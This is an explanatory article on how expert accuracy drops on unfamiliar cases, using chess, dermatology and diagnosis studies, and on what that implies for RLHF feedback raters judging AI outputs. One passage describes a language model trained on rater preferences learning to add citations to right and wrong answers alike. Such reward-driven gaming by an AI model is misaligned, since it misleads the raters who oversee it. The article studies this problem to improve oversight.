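# How expert judgment degrades outside familiar domains, and what that means for feedback raters

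## What do feedback raters judge, and what makes a case unfamiliar?

Expert judgment is skill at assessing a particular kind of case, such as a chest X-ray, a loan application or a mathematical proof. Researchers in medicine, forecasting and psychology have long studied how experts perform on cases unlike the ones they learned from. The experts' accuracy often drops, and their confidence usually drops less. This matters to AI developers because they train models partly on human judgments of the models' outputs. Feedback raters are the people paid to supply those judgments. Some are generalists, and others are programmers or mathematicians recruited for their expertise. As the models improve, more of the outputs that raters see are unfamiliar even to the specialists.

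### From one comparison to a changed model

The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that developers have already taught to predict text and then to answer questions. A rater sees a prompt and two of the model's answers, A and B, and marks which is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual form as a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. Before training, developers commonly reduce the rating to just A or B. These records are called preference data. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that if several raters have judged the same pair, developers first combine their ratings, for instance by majority vote.

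Developers then train a reward model on the preference data. It gives any text a score, and a formula turns the gap between two scores into a predicted chance that raters would prefer one text to the other. Next, the original model writes many answers to a range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters take no part in this last stage, but any errors the reward model has learned from them still affect the training. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but they depend just as much on the raters.

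The single bit doesn't record confidence, so a rater who is nearly certain and a rater who is guessing leave the same record. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than its rival, and both may be wrong. A rater can therefore judge the comparison accurately and still choose a wrong answer.

Developers rely on comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is supposed to be far easier than writing a good one. That seems true when the answer is a dinner recipe or a cover letter, but it is much less obvious when the rater could not have written either answer and has never seen one like it.

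The method also keeps producing such answers. Lambert explains that comparisons work best when they come from the current family of models, so developers return to raters with new outputs as training goes on. Training changes those outputs, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a common source of error in preference data that the trained model may write responses unlike any the reward model was trained on. When a program can check an answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known result, developers can build the better-and-worse pair without a rater, which leaves people to judge the comparisons that no program can settle.

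### Scoring a rater

Suppose a rater makes 100 comparisons, states 80% confidence each time, and is right on 62. Scoring the rater this way requires known answers, so these must be test items, which are comparisons with a known right answer that a developer places among the ordinary ones.

The rater's *accuracy* is 62%. Coin flips would give 50%, so the rater shows a little *discrimination*, the ability to tell better from worse. With only 100 comparisons, this estimate is imprecise, and the rater's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 71%.

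*Calibration* is how closely raters' stated confidence matches the share of their judgments that are right at that confidence. When calibrated raters say they are 80% confident, they are right about 80 times in 100. *Overconfidence* is mean stated confidence minus the share of judgments that are right. For example, if mean confidence is 0.80 and the share right is 0.62, overconfidence is 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18.

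The *Brier score* rolls discrimination and calibration into one number. For each judgment, take the stated probability $p$ of being right, subtract the outcome $o$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and square the result. The score is the average over all $N$ judgments, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

This rater's score is 0.62 × 0.2² + 0.38 × 0.8² = 0.268. The table compares it with the scores the rater would have received for stating other confidence levels on the same 100 choices, and with the score of someone who chooses at random and reports 50% confidence.

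| Stated confidence | Right out of 100 | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 62 | 0.18 | 0.268 |
| 62% every time | 62 | 0 | 0.236 |
| 90% on 50 (40 right), 70% on 50 (22 right) | 62 | 0.18 | 0.242 |
| Coin flips, 50% every time | 50 on average | 0 | 0.250 |

The rater is right more often than the coin but scores worse, only because of overstated confidence. Saying 62% would remove the penalty, which is the square of the overconfidence (0.18² = 0.032), but would not make any more comparisons correct. The third row matters most to a developer who wants to use stated confidence. That rater is just as overconfident on average, but the 90% judgments are right more often than the 70% ones, so the developer can tell which to trust less, whereas a flat 80% gives no way to tell which 38 choices to distrust.

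### What makes an output unfamiliar

A case is unfamiliar when it differs from the cases a judge learned from in ways that matter to the judgment, so a new typeface alone doesn't make a case unfamiliar. An AI output can be unfamiliar because of its subject, the particular case, or what produced it.

Unfamiliar cases are easiest to notice when the subject is new to the rater. A programmer comparing two answers about inheritance tax will probably know that the subject is outside their expertise, and anyone who reads their CV will probably know it too. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that human errors tend to cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, and that people who make them will often also say "I don't know". Developers can make some use of this by letting raters decline a comparison.

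Raters get much less warning when an unusual case falls within a subject they know. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, a Scientific American article by a mathematician, reports that chatbots tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the cutting edge. Every model the author had tried wrongly assumed that a piece of theory which holds for ordinary categories (a kind of abstract structure) carries over unchanged to an infinite-dimensional version. Specialists in that field would know this is false. A mathematician from a neighbouring field, who is also an expert by job title, would recognise the vocabulary and the ordinary theorem, and might well accept the step.

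Finally, a case can be unfamiliar because of its author, even when the rater knows the subject and the case is otherwise ordinary. Experienced readers do not check every line. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) says that human proofs have a "smell" that gives experts a first impression before they check any steps, because mathematicians with poor intuition tend to make surface mistakes as well as deep ones. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians also used to be terrible writers, and that AI "has broken that signal". In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he says that flawed AI proofs often look perfect, with errors that are hard to find but stupid once found. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) adds that human authors tend to leave traces where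 they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and that these traces show a reader where to look. A slickly written proof can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

Readers without those cues may use worse ones. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating model answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can add without making its answer more correct. The evaluators also reported overwhelming mental load, so people with a lighter workload might judge better.

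Researchers disagree about how much AI mistakes differ from human ones. Schneier and Sanders wrote in January 2025 that model errors fall almost evenly across topics and are stated as confidently as correct answers. This conflicts somewhat with the mathematician's report that errors cluster at the research frontier. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that human and AI mistakes are similar. The researchers studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they searched for a small set of edits to a correct program that would reproduce it exactly. They found such edits for about half of the wrong answers from both people and models. Both favoured rules simpler than the true one,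 and rules that fitted only some of the examples.

On these puzzles at least, about half of the machine errors are ones a person might make, and the other half remain unexplained. The puzzles are grids with no prose, so the finding doesn't show whether a rater would catch the same kind of slip inside a fluent argument. Models can also fail where people find the task easy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word puzzles and found that they missed some words, including "data" and "papa", over 92% of the time, although more than 80% of people found them. A rater who checks most carefully where the task feels hard would be looking in the wrong place for these errors.

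### Unfamiliar is not the same as difficult

A case is difficult if most competent judges get it wrong, whether or not they have seen that kind of case before. Unfamiliarity depends on the individual judge. A borderline heart tracing may be difficult even for a cardiologist who reads fifty a day. A rash that any dermatologist would recognize at a glance is easy by this definition but still unfamiliar to the cardiologist.

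Unfamiliar cases and difficult cases need different remedies. The unfamiliar rash needs a different doctor. For a difficult case, getting more opinions from the same pool can make the verdict less accurate. If five independent judges each have a 40% chance of being right, their majority verdict is right only 32% of the time.

Many studies vary only difficulty, mostly because researchers can measure it directly from the answers. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of language models on Dutch word puzzles, sorts items by how many of three human judgments were correct. To measure unfamiliarity, researchers would need to know what each judge had learned from and have a defensible view of which differences matter, and few datasets provide either. The cleanest design gives the same cases to judges who are familiar with that kind of case and judges who are not. Without this comparison, a drop in accuracy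 on "novel" cases may only mean that those cases were harder for everyone.

Difficulty for people is also only a rough guide to difficulty for models. In the Dutch test, models were generally more accurate on items that more of the human judgments got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on the 43 items that all three human judgments got wrong, solved 72.5% of them. A rater who made the same mistakes and marked the model's answers against their own would often have penalised correct answers.

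### When there is no right answer

Every measure so far assumes there is a right answer. Lambert compares a question about who is president of the United States with two AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish. A rater can get the question wrong, but it is hard to say what would make a judgment of the poems wrong.

Coyne sorts such cases by the raters' role. Raters may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for, in which case they are accurate if they match what the designers would have said. They may instead provide evidence. Expertise helps when the evidence is about a fact, but evidence about what a community believes or prefers requires a representative sample, not experts. Or raters may hold a kind of authority, as a representative panel whose choice settles the matter. Such a panel has no external standard to match, and agreement among its members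 doesn't show quality, since a divided public should produce a divided panel.

Real comparisons mix these. A rater may have to choose between a medical answer that is correct but cold and one that is kind but wrong. Coyne recommends splitting the rater's task into separate dimensions. This matters even more for unfamiliar outputs, because a rater who can't follow the pharmacology can still judge tone well, and a single overall rating doesn't show which of the two decided the choice.

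Novelty is a problem for questions of taste too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters facing a new kind of scenario often form a preference on the spot, from whatever is salient, and that some answers reflect no preference at all. The relevant measure here is consistency, meaning whether the same person gives the same answer when the item is shown again later, reworded or in another order. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human ratings, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. These figures show how much a result can depend on people who may have had no settled view, but they do not isolate the effect of novelty, which is only one cause of inconsistency.

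### Why the question matters more in 2026

Models now produce work that few specialists can judge unaided. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is correct, but Alpöge published no version in ordinary mathematical prose, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes mathematicians scrambling to understand it.

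Most AI output comes without a check of that kind. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, makes this point about mathematics and adds that flaws in new papers are getting harder to spot on the surface. By August 2026, a public database of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős held dozens of AI-generated proofs. *Mathematics in the age of AI* reports that, for a substantial number of these proofs, no expert had volunteered to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to. A feedback rater comparing two such proofs on a form with no tie option still has to pick one.

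## Why does expert skill stay close to the cases it was learned on?

A rater choosing between two proofs they can't follow will usually still feel that one looks better. Psychologists explain such impressions as recognition. A cue in the case calls up a pattern the judge has stored from earlier cases, along with what the judge learned about such cases. Herbert Simon, a founder of this line of research, wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". If Simon was right, a quick judgment can only be as good as the match between the new case and the old ones.

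### Patterns in memory

Much of the evidence comes from chess, where game results give every player a rating, so researchers don't have to rely on reputation. Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that grandmasters quickly spotted the most promising moves, which mediocre players often never considered. In 1973 William Chase and Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master replaced the pieces in larger groups than weaker players did, which suggests that the master remembered familiar clusters. Recall was much worse when the pieces were arranged randomly. Chase and Simon estimated that masters can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn that many, according to Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

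Estimates of how many patterns chess experts store are rough. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, list figures from 10,000 to 300,000, which researchers derived indirectly from computer simulations of the memory task. How specific the patterns are matters more here than how many there are. Gobet and Simon tested their specificity with mirror images of chess positions. A mirror image keeps the pieces in the same relation to one another, so players who stored only those relations should have remembered it as well as the original. Players remembered the mirror images less well, and Gobet and Simon concluded that each stored pattern is a particular group of pieces on particular squares.

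Klein found something similar among fire commanders, who have no time to compare options. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it only if they foresaw a problem. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. When researchers took them through particular incidents, the nurses described a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so an equally experienced nurse from an adult ward might have found those cues reassuring.

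### What it takes to learn the right patterns

Kahneman had long studied how often intuition fails, while Klein had long studied experts whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but settled on the same two conditions for skilled intuition. First, the environment must offer valid cues, meaning things a judge could notice that have a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the judge must have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

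A building about to collapse in a fire very probably gives some early sign. Share prices probably don't give early signs of where they are heading, because traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted them. People can still develop skill when luck affects the results. Poker players can't win every hand, but better bets pay off more often, so players can learn which bets are better. Long-range political forecasting seems to offer too little to learn from, and the specialists Philip Tetlock followed did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

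Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they studied different kinds of work. Those who found experts flawed had mostly looked at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found them impressive had looked at fields such as physics, where the object of study stays the same. Shanteau's review found real skill in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The second group is no less educated or intelligent, but the outcomes in their work are less predictable and they get worse feedback.

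Nurses, physicians and auditors can have real skill at some tasks of their profession and none at others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors who are good with hard data such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

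The analyst's case shows why the boundary is hard to see. Both judgments concern the same company and draw on much of the same knowledge, so success at one makes the analyst feel safe making the other. Kahneman and Klein say that professionals and the people watching them both struggle to tell where the skill ends. A job title doesn't show where it ends either. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count someone as an expert only if their performance is superior and reproducible, but they note that some researchers use peer nominations, which rest on credentials or reputation. A developer who recruits raters by their degrees is also relying on credentials, which are a weaker test of expertise than performance.

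An answer often comes to mind even when people have no skill at a task. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at four. When asked to guess her grades, most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. They answer an easier question, how precocious she was, instead of the one they were asked. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* relied on an answer's length and number of citations, and may also have been substituting an easier question.

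### Experience that teaches the wrong lesson

A judge can also get plenty of feedback and learn something false from it. In the early 20th century, a physician in New York became known for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were obvious. He felt patients' tongues, and his predictions kept coming true because he spread the disease from patient to patient on his unwashed hands. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *wicked* when feedback is missing, poor or misleading, as it was here, and *kind* when feedback is accurate and plentiful. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, adds that people in wicked environments can learn to be confident in responses that are quite inaccurate.

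*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) later made the idea more exact by separating the setting where a person learns from the setting where they use what they learned. Its example is a personnel manager who hires only candidates who score above 10 on a test, and so never finds out how the others would have done. If the people hired also get excellent mentors, the test will look more predictive than it is. If the local university lowers its standards and the best candidates stop applying, the manager's experience comes from a group of applicants that no longer exists. In each case the two settings differ systematically, so more years of the same experience may not help.

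People usually assume that the setting they learned in matches the one they are judging in. Hogarth and colleagues suggest that they do so partly because it is easy, and partly because even someone who knows that cases are missing has no obvious way to correct for them. The framework defines an unfamiliar case fairly exactly, as one that the learning setting left out. But it sorts environments into types and doesn't predict how much accuracy a judge will lose. Hogarth and colleagues point out that judgments in a kind but very noisy environment can be worse than in some wicked ones.

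### Chess players outside their own openings

Chess meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions about as well as any activity does. They name it as one of the few activities in which a master won't meet genuinely new challenges. Chess is therefore a good place to look for expert skill that holds up across a whole field.

Chess players specialise in particular openings (the first phase of the game), partly because there is so much to learn. Chassy and Gobet compared 76,562 games played in 2008 with a database of known opening moves and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 of them. A move memorised for one sequence is of no use in another.

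Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, gave expert chess players positions to remember and problems to solve, some from their own openings and some from outside them. The players specialised in different openings but were about equally strong overall. They did better at both tasks with positions from their own openings, where they performed like players about one standard deviation stronger. That difference equals 200 points on the usual rating scale, and Chassy and Gobet estimate that a player rated 200 points above an opponent has a 75.8% chance of winning.

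This design isolates familiarity better than most. The players specialised in different openings, so a position that is unfamiliar to one expert can be familiar to another. If one opening produced harder positions, they would be harder for everyone, and its own specialists wouldn't do better there than elsewhere. Overall skill can't explain the result either, since the players were at a similar level. The main weakness is that players choose their openings. Someone with a talent for cramped defensive positions may take up an opening that leads to them, so part of the advantage would come from talent rather than the years spent on that opening.

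Chassy and Gobet restate the result as a loss, saying that a grandmaster outside their specialism would play only at the level of a master. This isn't quite the same claim as a gain within the specialism, but it is worth taking seriously because players earn their ratings mostly in games they have steered, as far as the opponent allows, towards openings they know. Their ratings may therefore overstate how well they would play in unfamiliar openings. A professional reputation probably has the same flaw, because it is based on the cases a person usually handles.

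The players also searched differently outside their openings. They considered more moves and followed each a shorter distance, whereas in their own openings they followed a few candidate moves a long way ahead. Recognition theory would predict this, since a player who doesn't recognise the position has less guidance on which moves to ignore. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that familiarity matters more than general-purpose strategy in how an expert tackles a problem, and that the search for such strategies to teach future experts is unlikely to succeed.

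Experts can perform worse on a position that looks familiar than on one that looks strange. *Inflexibility of experts—reality or myth?* used chess problems that had a familiar, adequate solution and a better but less well-known one. It reports that the familiar solution stopped even experts from finding the better one, and cut their problem-solving to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smallest among the strongest players. This loss is three times the size of the specialization effect, though the problems were designed to mislead and the two figures come from different tasks. For a rater, the equivalent would be an answer that closely resembles a standard solution but departs from it at one step.

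### What carries over

Experts keep much of their skill when they leave familiar ground. The master class in Chassy and Gobet's data starts at a rating of 2200, 3.5 standard deviations above the average of 1500, so a grandmaster who drops to that level is still far better than most players.

Strong players remember even random positions slightly better than weak players do. In 12 of 13 experiments with briefly shown random boards, the strongest group recalled more than the weakest. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would come out ahead in at least 12 of the 13 about once in 600 tries. This is weak evidence against recognition theory, because someone who knows 50,000 patterns will find a few of them by chance on a random board.

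Lane and Chang, in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, offer a more serious challenge. They argue that stronger players remember positions better partly because they have better conceptual knowledge, not only because they have stored more patterns. Concepts should transfer to unfamiliar positions better than patterns do. Chassy and Gobet make a related distinction between knowledge with a single use, such as a memorised opening move, and knowledge with many uses, such as a principle or tactical idea that a player can adapt to different positions. Presumably a grandmaster still plays at master level in an unfamiliar opening mostly because of this second kind of knowledge.

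Experts can also work a problem out instead of relying on recognition. Chassy and Gobet report that strong players rely mostly on patterns when a position is simple or time is short, but search extensively when it is complex and they have time to think. Hogarth describes psychologist Kenneth Hammond's argument that intuition without systematic bias is rarely exactly right but seldom wildly wrong, whereas one slip in a calculation can ruin the whole result. An expert with enough time may therefore still get an unfamiliar case right, though the work will be slower and the occasional mistake may be large. A rater with a quota to meet may not have time for this kind of analysis.

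People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have found. Kahneman and Klein mention that strong grandmasters couldn't see some of the patterns that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw, but could recognise that the idea behind a move was sound when someone led them through it. They also cite a puzzle that asks for one word linked to "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky" quickly, but everyone accepts it on hearing it. These examples support the assumption behind comparison data, that judging an answer is easier than producing one, but in both of them the judge already has the relevant knowledge. Someone who had never heard of a skylight or a skyrocket couldn't tell that "sky" was right.

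Klein defends experts mainly by arguing that good ones notice when a case is unusual. He sees authentic expertise in the way some physicians realise that a patient's symptoms don't fit any familiar category and deliberately search for the true diagnosis. Engineers and weather forecasters also tend to decline questions outside their competence, and Kahneman and Klein link this tendency to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Kahneman is more interested in professionals who apply knowledge that worked for one task to another where it doesn't.

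Both of them can be right, because noticing an anomaly is a kind of recognition. An expert who knows what normal cases look like can tell when a case is different, as long as the difference is visible. It is much harder for experts to notice that their own impression came from the wrong source, and their confidence is a poor guide. AI outputs are difficult to judge for this reason, because a flawed proof that looks perfect doesn't trigger the sense that something is wrong, which Klein's experts rely on.

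Some experts may cope with novelty better than others. In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished *routine* expertise, which is fast and accurate on familiar procedures, from *adaptive* expertise, which involves understanding why procedures work well enough to invent new ones. They thought adaptive expertise grows where conditions vary, where people value understanding over efficiency, and where rewards for performance are weak enough that people feel free to experiment. Later researchers treat the two as ends of a continuum and report benefits of adaptive expertise in technical troubleshooting and medical diagnosis. The idea is plausible, but it can't explain why someone did well on new problems if that success is the only evidence that they are an adaptive expert. It would help a developer choose raters only if a test could identify adaptive experts beforehand.

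### What can a rater learn from rating?

Many specialist raters learned their skill under good conditions. A programmer often finds out within minutes whether a piece of code runs, and mathematicians are on Shanteau's list of professions with real skill. But these raters learned most of that skill on work by people. Some of their cues, such as a counterexample to a theorem, concern the subject itself and stay valid whoever the author is. Clumsy writing, which used to accompany bad mathematics, is a cue about the author, and cues of that kind can fail when the author is a model.

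Training a language model on raters' preferences can make the cues they rely on less reliable. Suppose raters tend to prefer answers with more citations, because in their experience careful writers cite more. The reward model learns this preference, and the next version of the language model adds citations to its right and wrong answers alike. Raters can then infer much less from the number of citations. Like the typhoid physician, the raters have changed the cases they go on to judge, but their influence made a cue less reliable, whereas the physician's made one look more reliable than it was.

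Raters can make thousands of comparisons and learn nothing about their accuracy if nobody tells them which ones they got right, though they will probably get faster and perhaps more consistent. The consequences of their choices appear later, in the behaviour of a model trained on everyone's choices together, and no rater could trace a good or bad result back to a particular comparison. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, this feedback is about as poor as it can be.

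A developer can easily tell raters how often they agree with their colleagues. This feedback is quick, clear and potentially plentiful, so it resembles a kind environment, but it teaches raters to predict their colleagues. That may be close enough on familiar outputs, where colleagues are mostly right, but it can badly mislead raters on unfamiliar ones. If a panel's majority verdict is right on only 32 comparisons in 100, as with the five 40%-accurate judges earlier, a new rater who gets all 100 right will agree with the panel on only those 32. A rater who has learned to guess the panel's verdict could agree on nearly all 100. If agreement affects pay, the accurate rater has a strong reason to start guessing the panel's verdict too.

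Agreement is better feedback when there is no fact to get right. For example, if the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgments, the right feedback is to tell them quickly what the designers would have chosen. Even then, agreement with other raters is only a substitute for knowing the designers' choice.

Test items come closest to meeting both conditions. Raters get fast feedback about truth if the developer shows them the correct answer straight after each item, but they learn nothing if the developer keeps the results private and uses them only for scoring. Because test items need known answers, they tend to come from settled questions or from problems that a program can check. In Hogarth and colleagues' terms, the learning setting leaves out many of the cases that matter most in the target setting. Training on test items could therefore produce fractionated expertise, with raters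 becoming very good at the items but no better at judging new research.

Researchers can sometimes design better practice. Hogarth and Soyer let people watch the outcomes of simulated random processes one after another, and their judgments became quite accurate on probability problems that people usually get wrong. Hogarth and colleagues take this as a reason to create kind environments deliberately. The simulation worked because it could generate correct outcomes on demand. A developer can give raters similar feedback on code by running its tests, but can't do so for a new proof until a specialist or a proof checker has settled whether it is right.

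## How accurate are clinicians on cases unlike those they trained on?

Unlike a rating, a diagnosis can often be confirmed as right or wrong by a biopsy, a blood test or the patient's later course. Researchers can therefore give many doctors the same case and count how many diagnose it correctly. The few studies that vary how familiar a case is to the doctor report smaller drops in accuracy than those that compare easy cases with hard ones.

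### Easy and hard cases for the same doctors

In an experiment published in 2013, 118 general internists from across the United States diagnosed four written cases online, two easier and two harder. They received each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results, and the definitive test result. After each stage, they listed one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

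The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their mean confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones, a difference the researchers thought was probably too small to matter in the clinic. If 7.2 out of 10 is read as a 72% chance of being right, which the doctors may not have intended, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and about 58 on the harder ones.

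The experiment varied how difficult the cases were, not how familiar they were to the doctors. All the doctors came from one specialty, and the results don't separate those who knew the diseases well from those who didn't. The experiment also used only two cases at each difficulty level, so the size of the drop depends heavily on which cases the researchers picked. A different pair of hard cases might have produced 20% accuracy instead of 5.8%.

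### The same disease on lighter and darker skin

Skin disease allows a better test of familiarity, because the same disease can look different on different patients. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries for *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. The doctors viewed photographs from a set of 364 that covered 46 diseases, and typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph. Dermatology textbooks and training programmes underrepresent dark skin, so many doctors will have learned these diseases mainly from light skin.

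The main results come from the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who diagnosed at least ten photographs and recognised a simple case of acne at the start.

| | Dermatologists | Primary-care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | 27% | 14% |
| Any of three diagnoses right | 38% | 19% |
| Loss on dark skin, first diagnosis | 5 points | 3 points |
| Loss on dark skin, any of three | 3 points | 4 points |

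Three of the four losses are statistically significant, but the dermatologists' 3-point loss could be chance. Specialty affected accuracy much more than skin tone did. According to MIT News' *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease*, dermatologists got about 34% of the darker-skin images right, far above generalists' overall accuracy.

For some diseases, the loss of accuracy was much larger than the average. Dermatologists' first diagnosis was 20 points less accurate on dark skin for Lyme disease, 19 points for pityriasis rosea (a common, harmless rash) and 18 points for atopic dermatitis. The classic Lyme rash is a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin, but on darker skin it may be brown, black, purple or off-white. A doctor who learned to look for a red ring may not see one. Lichen planus was the only one of the eight main diseases that dermatologists diagnosed more accurately on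 dark skin. It typically has a violet hue that is more common on dark skin.

The best evidence that unfamiliarity lowers accuracy is that primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light. The photographs were no harder for these doctors than for their colleagues, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Among dermatologists, patient mix made no detectable difference. Their lower accuracy on dark skin could come from unfamiliarity or from photographs that are harder for everyone, for instance because inflammation shows up less clearly.

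Groh and colleagues also asked the doctors about their training. Generalists who called their training sufficient did about 5 points better on dark skin, relative to light, than those who called it insufficient, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.079). Dermatologists' opinions of their training didn't predict their accuracy, and years of experience didn't predict accuracy in either group. That fits Hogarth's point that more practice on the same kind of case may not help with a different kind.

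After giving their own diagnoses, the doctors saw a suggestion from an image classifier that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. One version was right 47% of the time. The researchers corrected 65% of its errors to make a second version that was right 84% of the time. With the weaker version, the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnosis on the eight main diseases rose from 27% to 36%, and generalists' rose from 13% to 22%.

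But the generalists gained more on light skin than on dark skin, so their accuracy gap between skin tones widened by 5 points. The dermatologists' gap didn't detectably change. The researchers' tentative explanation is that a suggestion prompts a doctor to consider a disease, and generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. If so, even advice that is equally good on every kind of case will help people less when the case is unfamiliar.

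Fewer than 2% of wrong suggestions led doctors to abandon a correct first diagnosis. But when all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their first choice 10% of the time, and generalists did so 14% of the time. When the button for adopting the suggestion as the first diagnosis came last on the form instead of first, the first diagnoses of aided dermatologists were 12 points less accurate and those of aided generalists were 7 points less accurate. Both effects are bigger than the average loss from skin tone, which is a little worrying for people who design forms for feedback raters.

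### Success on one case predicts little about the next

In the 1970s Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched physicians work through simulated cases. They found that doctors whom colleagues had nominated as outstanding worked much like the others, although they had expected the best diagnosticians to share a general method that worked on any problem. They also found that how well a doctor did depended heavily on the case, which medical educators call *content specificity*. Later studies typically put the correlation between a doctor's scores on two different cases between 0.1 and 0.3.

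At a correlation of 0.2, a doctor who scores one standard deviation above average on one case will, on average, score only a fifth of a standard deviation above average on the next. Scores become more dependable as cases accumulate. If $r$ is the average correlation between two cases, the expected correlation between total scores on two separate sets of $k$ cases is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

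With $r = 0.2$, doctors' scores on two sets of four cases should correlate at 0.5. Reaching 0.8 takes 16 cases in each set, or 36 if $r$ is only 0.1. A short qualifying test therefore gives a poor estimate of how good a doctor is. The same would hold for a rater if accuracy in judging AI outputs varies from case to case as much as diagnostic accuracy does. The formula also assumes that the two sets contain similar cases. Adding familiar cases to a test makes the score steadier, but doesn't make it better at predicting performance on unfamiliar ones.

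Content specificity alone doesn't show that unfamiliarity causes the errors, because scores on single cases are noisy and a doctor may miss a familiar diagnosis through inattention. Hertwig, Meier and colleagues (2013) give some idea of the noise in *Correlates of Diagnostic Accuracy in Patients with Nonspecific Complaints*. They gave 112 Swiss physicians six real histories of emergency patients with vague complaints such as weakness or tiredness. When 20 of the physicians diagnosed the same histories again four weeks later, the two sets of results correlated at only 0.61.

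The same experiment gave identical cases to doctors who differed in how familiar they were with such patients. Emergency physicians and hospital internists did about equally well, and their first diagnosis was right in an average of 2.2 of the six histories, compared with 1.5 for family practitioners. When any of three diagnoses could count as correct, the averages were 3.4 and 2.6. The difference is fairly large, and it can't be due to the family practitioners having harder cases.

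This result could be due to other differences between the groups. The family practitioners filled in the questionnaire away from the hospital and posted it back. More importantly, Hertwig and colleagues had no matching set of cases from family practice, on which the family practitioners might have come out ahead. So this experiment, unlike the chess experiment on openings, can't fully separate the effect of unfamiliarity from a difference in general skill.

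A similar gap appears among radiologists. In 2010, Elcin Zan and colleagues reported on more than 4,000 scans that came to Johns Hopkins from other hospitals. Neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and nervous system, reread the scans and disagreed with the first report in a clinically important way in just under 8% of cases. Where later evidence settled the disagreement, the neuroradiologists were usually right.

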